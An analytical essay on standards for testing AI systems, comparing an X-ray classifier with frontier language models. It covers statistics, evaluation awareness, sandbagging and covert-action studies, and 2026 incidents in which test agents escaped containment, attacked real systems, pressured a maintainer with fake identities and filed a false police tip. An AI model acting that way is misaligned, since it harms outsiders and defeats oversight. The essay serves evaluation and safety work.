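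- two to five items for looking at the model's behaviour by hand;
- 70–80% of the items for adjusting prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which the tester doesn't look at until the adjustments are finished.

These percentages are only a starting point, since a tester with a very large set of items can tune on a much smaller share. The classifier's developer needs the same discipline when choosing the cut-off at which a suspicious shadow counts as pneumonia.

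A model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in interactive environments, and 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the 70.3% score that the other tasks were beyond the model.

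Both scores are useful, because the standard set-up lets testers compare models under the same conditions and the adapted one gives a better idea of what this model can do with help. The International Network similarly wants scoring rules to be the same for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For a dangerous ability, testers should generally want the higher figure, because someone who wants to misuse a model can adapt the set-up too.

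ARC-AGI-3 also became outdated very quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, scores with the adapted set-up were too high to measure further improvement. A standard that cited the test in March as proof of limited ability would already need revision, and standards bodies seldom work that fast. By contrast, a hospital can keep 95% sensitivity as a threshold even after every classifier on the market has passed it, because the hospital can still use the figure to estimate how many cases a classifier will miss. It needs new X-rays for testing when its patients or machines change, but it doesn't need to make the test harder as classifiers improve.

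### What 950 out of 1,000 supports

In the third stage, the evaluator has to say how certain the result is. Suppose the X-ray classifier flags 950 of 1,000 images that show pneumonia. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but a different 1,000 patients would probably have given a slightly different count. If the cases are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

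√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 93.6% to 96.4%. A tester who always calculates intervals this way will capture the true figure in about 95% of tests. With only 100 pneumonia cases instead of 1,000, the margin would be about four points each way.

The classifier's score of 95% therefore doesn't show that its sensitivity is at least 95%. It would have to flag 962 of the 1,000 for the lower end of the interval to reach 95% by the same formula. Specifications often leave open whether a threshold applies to the score or to the lower end of the interval, and a general standard could require developers to specify which. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly.

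This formula fails when a test produces no failures at all. The standard error is then zero, which would suggest that the tester knows the failure rate exactly. A better method is to ask how high the true failure rate *p* could be without making such a clean result surprising. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we treat anything below 5% as too unlikely, the highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

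(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99%, about one in 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, about one in a million |

A tester would need 2,995 trials without a failure to support the claim that a model meets a chemical-weapons requirement like the one in the previous section, which calls for refusing at least 99.9% of attempts. If the model complied once, the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. If the developer wants to make the claim separately for each of 20 languages, the tester would need 59,900 trials even if the model never complied.

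Running three million trials on a language model may be affordable when the answers are short and software scores them. But if the software wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have about 3,000 harmless answers to check. A failure rate of one in a million is also not always reassuring, because a service that handles ten million relevant requests a day could produce ten failures daily.

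### Which trials count

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester of a language model writes 30 requests and words each in ten ways, giving 300 trials. If the ten versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. The bound will usually fall between these two figures, and the tester may not know where. Using a model to generate the prompts makes the problem worse if they all resemble one another.

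Someone testing the classifier can solve this more simply by using only one X-ray per patient. They can also get a fairly representative sample by including every adult X-rayed at several emergency departments over a few months. The results may not apply to a hospital in another country, but it is clear which patients the sample covered.

Developers can't draw a test sample from the future requests of open-ended use. Before release, they can only guess what people will ask or reuse requests sent to an earlier model. People may then change what they ask as they learn what the new model can do. Developers could sample these new requests, but only after the model is in use.

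Attackers are an even harder case because they look for requests that work and share them. A model may fail on one in a million requests from ordinary users and still fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. Random trials can't establish a limit on what such a person will find, however many are run. Testers can hire people to search for weaknesses, but, as with elicitation, a failed search is a measure of how hard they looked.

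### Two kinds of accuracy

Even a sound confidence interval can refer to either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. NIST published the report as AI 800-3, and its subject is related to that of AI 800-2.

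If a model always gets the same 160 questions right on a 200-question benchmark and the other 40 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and rerunning the test would add no information. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, with an interval of about 74% to 86%, because it might do better or worse on another 200 questions. If a second model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score changes from run to run, and averaging ten runs would reduce the margin of error on its benchmark accuracy from about 5.5 points to 1.8.

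Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether it is benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed test questions, or generalized accuracy, which covers a wider set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that the usual formula gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. It also notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. A buyer who reads that one model "beat" another should ask which comparison the evaluator made.

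Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which researchers in other fields have long used. A simple version would be

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. The evaluator treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider distribution and estimates everything together from all the models' answers.

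Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals, though it required more assumptions about the data. It also estimated the difficulty of every question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The writers may have mislabelled some questions, or people and models may find different questions hard.

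The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The NIST summary compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the task about simple tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did better on some questions than others. On the task about whether arguments are logically valid, they were more likely to change their answers to the same question.

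For someone deciding how to use a model, whether it fails predictably can matter more than its average score. The Princeton University researchers point out that a user can work around a model that always fails on the same tasks, but not one that fails unpredictably. They ran 14 frontier models more than 500 times in total and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Their results come from a limited set of benchmarks, and models have changed considerably since, but repeated runs are worth requiring whether or not reliability still lags behind accuracy.

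The classifier is a simple case within the same statistical framework. It normally returns the same label each time it receives the same image, so one run is enough to measure its accuracy on the test set, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of patients. In both cases, generalized accuracy applies only to items like those in the test. A hospital can't use a precise estimate for science questions to predict how well a model will explain X-ray reports.

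### Common rules and additions

Most of these rules can therefore go in a single standard. Any evaluator should state what the test is meant to measure, keep the final test items out of training and tuning, check the scoring against a trusted sample, and report an uncertainty interval and the population it applies to. The X-ray developer already has good reason to do all this. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft takes a compatible approach, with one four-stage method that organisations adapt to anything from a statistical model to a system of AI agents.

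Tests of general-purpose models need additional rules on elicitation. Evaluators should report which prompts and tools they tried, how many attempts and how much computing power they allowed, whether they were looking for typical or best performance, and what they would have tried next with more time. Without this information, a model's failure on a test for a dangerous ability is little evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators also need rules for counting closely related prompts, repeating runs and replacing saturated benchmarks.

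These additions mostly apply to language models of every size, since a small model's score also depends on its prompt. That weakens the case for reserving them for the frontier. NIST has in effect treated language models separately by writing AI 800-2 for them while keeping methods out of its general TEVV outline. The Frontier Model Forum can reply that undetected abilities do the most damage in the most capable models, so thorough elicitation, which is expensive, is most worth requiring there. That is a good reason to ask for more effort at the frontier, but the rules for reporting that effort can be the same for smaller models.

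The rules for automated benchmarks in AI 800-2 and the International Network's guidance cover only part of what developers need. The Network's guidance excludes attempts to break safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task. Developers rely on these kinds of evidence for their most serious claims about frontier models.

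## Testing models that recognise tests or act during them

Ordinary test standards rely on two assumptions that seldom need stating: that the thing tested behaves the same outside the test, and that the test harms nobody.

The X-ray classifier satisfies both. A test image reaches it in the same form as a patient's. The classifier may still do better in the test, perhaps because the tester picked sharper images, but the tester can fix that by picking more typical ones. Its mistakes go into a table of results, where they hurt nobody. (A trial in which doctors act on the labels could hurt patients, and medicine has long had rules for such trials.)

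A frontier model's training data usually includes much writing about AI testing, and test prompts are often recognisable as tests. Like any other feature of a prompt, this can change how the model behaves. If the model has tools, it can also act during a test, and its actions may reach people who don't know the test is happening.

### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking models to estimate how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The samples came from 61 datasets and included both tests and real use. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time, compared with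 92% for the study's human baseline and 50% for guessing. These models are now old, and later ones may well do better. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is in one otherwise.

Recognising a test does no damage to the result unless the model also acts differently because of it. Suppose a model treats a share *r* of test cases as tests. It misbehaves at rate *t* in those cases and at rate *u* in the cases it treats as real. The tester will measure

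*m* = *rt* + (1 − *r*)*u*

If *r* is 80%, *t* is zero and *u* is 5%, the measured rate is 1%. The rate for users whose requests the model treats as real is 5%, five times as high. If *t* and *u* are equal, the measured rate matches the rate for those users, even when the model recognises every test case.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, across 26 evaluations. Extra training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that such awareness made covert actions rarer, and could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

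A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its ability because of what the score will lead to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues gave models a multiplication test along with documents about how the developers would use the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The researchers planted the incentive, so the experiment can't show how often models sandbag in ordinary testing. But it does mean that a low score on a dangerous task could be due to sandbagging, as well as to lack of ability or poor elicitation.

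### Mistaking real systems for a test

Some of the best evidence on models from 2026 comes from the opposite error, in which a model mistakes a real environment for a test. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning.

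In July Anthropic had largely accepted that description. It then reran the model from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence each time. When there were clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to judge that they came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that its own July claims about what the model believed had been too strong.

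Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure is therefore hard to interpret, because the newer models might stop if the systems were real, or they might still claim that the systems were simulated and carry on, as Mythos 5 did.

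A model can also act on a mistaken idea of how the test works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another incident from that year, in which most of the agents already had the answer they needed. Some had read a public description of the scoring and concluded that the answer alone would not be enough, so they kept attacking outside systems for days. OpenAI's own scoring did not include the extra check they expected. Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of a test was associated with better conduct, but in this incident it contributed to worse conduct. Testers therefore can't assume that test awareness always skews results in the same direction.

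### The diesel comparison

One could reply that this problem is not new and needs no new theory of testing, because manufacturers have built ordinary products to detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the excess emissions by driving cars with portable measuring equipment, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure.

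The comparison holds for the remedy. A published, standardised test is useful for comparing products but easy to recognise, so a regulator also needs some measurements from ordinary use.

But people at Volkswagen chose to include that software. A standard can forbid such a choice, an inspector can look for the code, and prosecutors can find out who approved it. A model's developer could truthfully declare that it had built in no test detection, and the model might still behave differently in tests. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. A rule against intentional cheating would therefore not cover this, so a standard would have to require testers to measure how differently the model behaves when tested.

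Road testing also applies imperfectly to AI models. A car emits nitrogen oxides all the time, so a few hours of driving is informative. A model's harmful actions may be rare, and a developer who relies on ordinary use to reveal them has to release the model first.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face incident began in July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on several models, mainly an internal research model. OpenAI had not given the models internet access, but they got it by exploiting flaws in an internal software service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

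Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, connected the two events the next day, and made its involvement public on 21 July after telling Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp how serious it was. OpenAI has since locked away the research model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), delayed some training runs, tightened isolation and put more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning.

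The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The test environments belonged to Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

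The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them on 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that the same kind of misconfiguration at Irregular had also let an OpenAI model break into a real website.

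The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it tested internet access. It wanted to know what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. They told GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties.

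Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Comparing these rates could mislead because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries in a similar way. The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that one run cannot affect another, so a tester whose agents can reach a shared system has to check that assumption before using those intervals.

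Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) concerns less serious behaviour in more ordinary work. Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given.

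The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 18 July, while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam. They had heard nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent (date from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*).

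*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Tests of web research are hard to imitate offline, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the October report. Other developers run these tests on the live web, so a company that stops doing so may no longer have scores comparable with theirs. The suspension is to last until Anthropic has checked its security and monitoring measures.

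### What testers would have to do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to run the tests in an isolated environment, without internet access unless there is a reason for it. The tester should confirm the isolation before every evaluation. Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed, and give the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false, as they did at Irregular.

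Testers must also check that each task has a solution within its limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. At AISI, faulty prompts made some runs look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. Such prompts are easy to fix, but they can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because other agents did so even though they had the instructions they needed.

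Monitoring has to work while the test is running. A general security system alerted AISI three days after the behaviour began, and Anthropic found most of its cases by reading old transcripts. The monitor also has to be given the permitted scope and to check actions as well as reasoning. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the earlier incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's repeated statements that nothing was real.

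A rule on notifying affected organisations would need two deadlines, one for checking test records and one for giving notice once an incident is found. Anthropic began telling the three organisations within three days of finding the July incidents, which would satisfy most reporting rules, but one of those break-ins was already about three months old. If the only deadline starts at discovery, testers benefit from not looking for incidents. A standard could therefore also require testers to keep complete records and review them within, say, a week of any test that could reach outside systems.

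To check how realistic a test is, testers could mix its transcripts with ones from real use and see whether another copy of the model can tell them apart, as Needham and colleagues did. It would be more useful to repeat part of the test with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test, and report how much the model's behaviour changes. That comes closer to measuring the difference between *t* and *u*, which spoils the result.

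Testers should also disclose the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, and report results for those runs separately. This share is a minimum estimate of how often the model recognised a test, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers. A standard should not set a limit on it, because a developer could meet the limit by training the model to stop mentioning tests.

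A sealed environment with explicit limits is safer, but it is also easier for a model to recognise as a test. Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise was safe to run, but because it was simulated, the company is cautious about applying its results to the real world. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should accept the loss of realism. It is harder to test whether a model respects unstated limits, and Anthropic describes this as open research. A report on such a test should at least state what the prompt forbade.

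### Frontier models or any agent

The rules on containment, monitoring and notice should apply to any agent whose test could affect outsiders. Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form, which a much weaker agent with a browser could also have done. Park also reports that a research model below the frontier submitted forms it shouldn't have. A standard limited to the most capable models would have covered neither model.

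More capable models need stricter containment. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, where the models used a path that was already open. It was not enough at OpenAI, where the models found new flaws in the barrier. Testers of models that can do this need several layers of protection and need to test the barrier itself, but a company testing a booking agent may need only dummy accounts and a block on real payments.

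Realism checks and disclosure also apply beyond the frontier, since any language model can behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. They matter most when a developer relies on a test to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will behave well without supervision. Someone measuring how accurately a small model sorts invoices could reasonably skip them. The developer of the X-ray classifier could answer the whole set with one line stating that the system returns a label and cannot take actions.

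## Validating a model and the products built on it

A hospital can validate the X-ray classifier because it knows its own patients, machines and radiologists. The developer of a frontier model can't validate it for a single use, since customers may build thousands of products on it. One answer is to write standards only for the products, not for the model.

### The case for testing products

Wang and colleagues make this argument about regulation, and most of it also applies to standards. Narrow systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help somebody make a decision, so one set of rules on fairness and accountability can cover them. General-purpose models have no such common purpose. The same model may write children's stories, where the risk is unsuitable material, and draft legal documents, where the risks are invented cases and leaked client secrets. A rule for the model has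 to leave out the risks specific to each use, which leaves mostly technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Technical properties are also a poor guide to harm. A threshold for computing power can cover a harmless climate model but not a cheap bot that spreads false stories. Companies can also redesign their products to avoid such rules. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which may be at least as risky.

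Rules about uses can draw on the knowledge of people who already understand the harm. A radiologist knows which mistakes in a report could hurt a patient, but a model developer probably doesn't. These rules also go out of date more slowly, as with the hospital's 95% threshold for the classifier. Yet testers often concentrate on the model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise red teams, the people who look for ways a system could fail, for focusing on flaws in models while neglecting the products, users and organisations around them.

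Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to target AI systems according to what they do and the consequences. They would allow rules based on technical properties only as a last resort, if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They would also have regulators look at the whole "risk chain" from a person's intention to the final harm, including the steps that don't involve AI. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, and suppliers can screen their customers regardless of which AI model they have used.

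### Drafting radiology reports

Suppose a vendor builds a product that uses a frontier model to turn a radiologist's dictated findings into a draft report. The vendor writes the prompt and connects the model to a database of clinical guidelines. The radiologist corrects and signs each draft, and the hospital produces 50,000 of these reports a year.

In the United States, the legal status of such a product depends on its use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. One of its examples, quoted by Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, is almost identical to this product: software that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation for a professional to review. FDA would previously have regulated that software as a device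 but now generally won't. It would still regulate software that analysed the X-ray itself, even if the software used the same model. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA has kept its reading of the law but is choosing not to enforce it against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

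The hospital may therefore buy the report drafter without any regulator having examined it. It needs answers from several places:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model is this, and what did it learn from? | Model developer |
| How often does it drop or invent facts when it summarises medical text? | Model developer, for medical text in general |
| Does the draft include every finding from this hospital's dictation, with its abbreviations and accents? | Vendor and hospital |
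| Do the recommendations match the guidelines this hospital follows? | Vendor and hospital |
| How many errors do radiologists catch at the end of a night shift? | Hospital |
| Did an error come from the model's training or the vendor's prompt? | Often nobody, since the developer can't see the prompt and the vendor can't see the training |
| How carefully will radiologists check drafts after two years of good ones? | Nobody yet |

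The number of catches matters as much as the number of errors. Let *e* be the share of drafts with a serious error and *c* the share of those errors that radiologists catch. The share of signed reports that still contain a serious error is

*e*(1 − *c*)

If *e* is 2% and *c* is 90%, the share is 0.2%, or 100 reports a year. At a busier hospital with the same product and the same number of reports, radiologists might catch only 70% of the errors and miss 300. A better model can even lead to more faulty reports. If *e* falls to 1%, but radiologists come to trust the drafts and catch only 60% of the errors, 200 faulty reports get through instead of the original 100. These figures are invented, but they show why a hospital can't rely on the model developer's score. The developer can estimate *e* for similar text but has no way to estimate *c*.

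### Once the use is fixed

The vendor can write a specification for the report drafter much like the classifier's. The inputs are dictated findings on adult chest X-rays. A serious error is an omitted finding, an invented one, the wrong side of the body or a wrong measurement, as judged by two radiologists. If the limit is one serious error in 100 drafts, 300 independent drafts without one would be enough to support the claim that the drafter meets it. The vendor can also block most of the model's general abilities by not giving users a chat box or the model any other tools.

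FDA is considering a similar approach for products that do count as devices, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's plan to evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not the underlying model on its own. The manufacturer would first benchmark the device outside the clinic. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, lists ten things a benchmark might cover, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its scope and works equally well for different groups of patients.

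The second stage, clinical confirmation, would take place in real or realistic conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists options ranging from rerunning old cases to a prospective clinical study. One is shadow deployment, in which the device processes current cases but its output is not used in care. For the report drafter, this would measure *e* but not *c*, because the radiologists would not correct the drafts. The hospital would need a supervised trial to measure *c*.

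Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, remarks that the two stages "essentially describe verification and validation". That is largely right, but difficulties remain. FDA accepts that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testers to cover with a representative sample. Two good radiologists may also word the same report differently, so there is no single correct draft. According to Innolitics, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. Lenz also points out that FDA does not explain how manufacturers should write the requirements that would determine their pass marks. This is a smaller version of the specification problem. It is mild for the report drafter and would be much worse for a chatbot that answers any medical question.

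FDA has little practical experience with such products. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, apparently none of them generative, and MedTech Dive reported much the same in September 2026. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. But Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which may explain why others don't count it. The discussion paper isn't even draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance that followed.

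By Covington's reading of the paper, FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. Manufacturers would still have to show that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, and only the methods would be new. Those methods would apply to generative AI in general, so a tool that drafts reports would face the same tests whether it was built on a small language model or a frontier model. This is a reason not to reserve guidance for frontier models, at least for validation.

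US defence purchasing suggests that relying on general rules for AI also has drawbacks. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI project through the Defense Department's process for buying software. The core rules covered cybersecurity and building software in modules well enough, but gave little or no direction on tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and noticing when performance drifts. Much of the AI guidance was in supplementary documents, which left each office to interpret it. The study was based on documents, so offices may cope better in practice. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing process instead of creating a wholly separate one.

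### Harm outside any approved use

A hospital could validate its report-drafting tool perfectly and still not know whether the underlying model can help someone break into its network. It has no reason to test for that, and an attacker won't use the hospital's tool. They may use the developer's own chatbot or, if the model's weights are public, download the model and train away its refusals. Nobody has approved or validated that use, so a standard that covers only approved uses would miss it.

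Developers also run models they haven't released. When OpenAI's internal research model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was not part of any product, so no customer could have validated it. This is stronger evidence than a forecast of misuse, because the model harmed outsiders before there was a deployed system to which a standard could apply.

Tests for dangerous abilities also need specialists, a lot of computing time and often a version of the model without its safeguards, which no sensible developer would give to thousands of customers. If every vendor had to run these tests, most would run them badly or skip them, so it makes more sense for the developer to run them once. Wang and colleagues, who do not excuse developers from responsibility, themselves observe that there are few such developers and that they keep control of the core components.

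Their conditions for a technical rule also seem to fit these cases. A rule about uses is impractical when the user hides the use, and Wang and colleagues give catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, as a reason to act before release. It is harder to say whether the benefits outweigh the costs without good figures for what the tests cost.

As NIST uses the terms, a test for hacking ability is an evaluation but not validation. The argument for testing products is therefore convincing when applied to validation, and a standard can accept it and still require developers to evaluate their models.

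The two jobs also differ in timing. FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. This kind of trade could work for the report drafter, since the hospital can compare drafts with signed reports and switch the product off if errors rise. But a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so monitoring can't replace testing before release.

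### Passing the evidence on

The vendor will want to rely on some of the developer's results, an arrangement that predates language models. Under FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a manufacturer that builds off-the-shelf software into a device has to assess whether the software's developer did its work adequately. That is hard when the developer keeps its training data and many of its tests secret.

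FDA's proposed solution is a voluntary "master file". Hall Render explains that a model developer would send FDA confidential information, such as the model's known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the developer's commitments about updates. A vendor could then refer to the file, with permission, when applying to sell a device. FDA's reviewers would read the file, but the vendor might not, and having a file would not mean that the model was approved for any use. A vendor who can't read the file may struggle to tell which of the model's weaknesses matter for its own product. Innolitics quotes FDA as recognising that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

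Every result should come with the conditions of the test. To record these properly, people need to agree on where the model ends and the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the existing definitions inconsistent. It proposes counting as the model only the trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the exact structure that turns inputs into outputs. An adapter (a small set of extra trained parameters) therefore belongs to the model. The system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), databases and filters belong to the system, although a filter may contain a trained model of its own.

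Companies don't label their products this way. Sun and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters applied to the product. A vendor that finds a refusal rate in such a document has to ask whether the filters were on during the test and whether they will be on in its own product.

A change to either part can make earlier evidence invalid. For the report drafter, the main cases would be these:

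| Change | Part affected | Evidence that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies a new version | Model | Nearly all of it, including the developer's own results |
| The vendor fine-tunes the model on old reports | Model | The developer's results on abilities and refusals; the hospital's error rates |
| The vendor rewrites the system prompt or replaces the guideline database | System | The hospital's error rates, and possibly the results on refusals |
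| The vendor adds a tool that files reports without a signature | System | Everything that assumed a radiologist would check the draft |
| The vendor removes a safety filter | System | Any result measured with the filter on |

New tools mostly threaten results showing that the model couldn't do something, since the extra tool may be just what it lacked.

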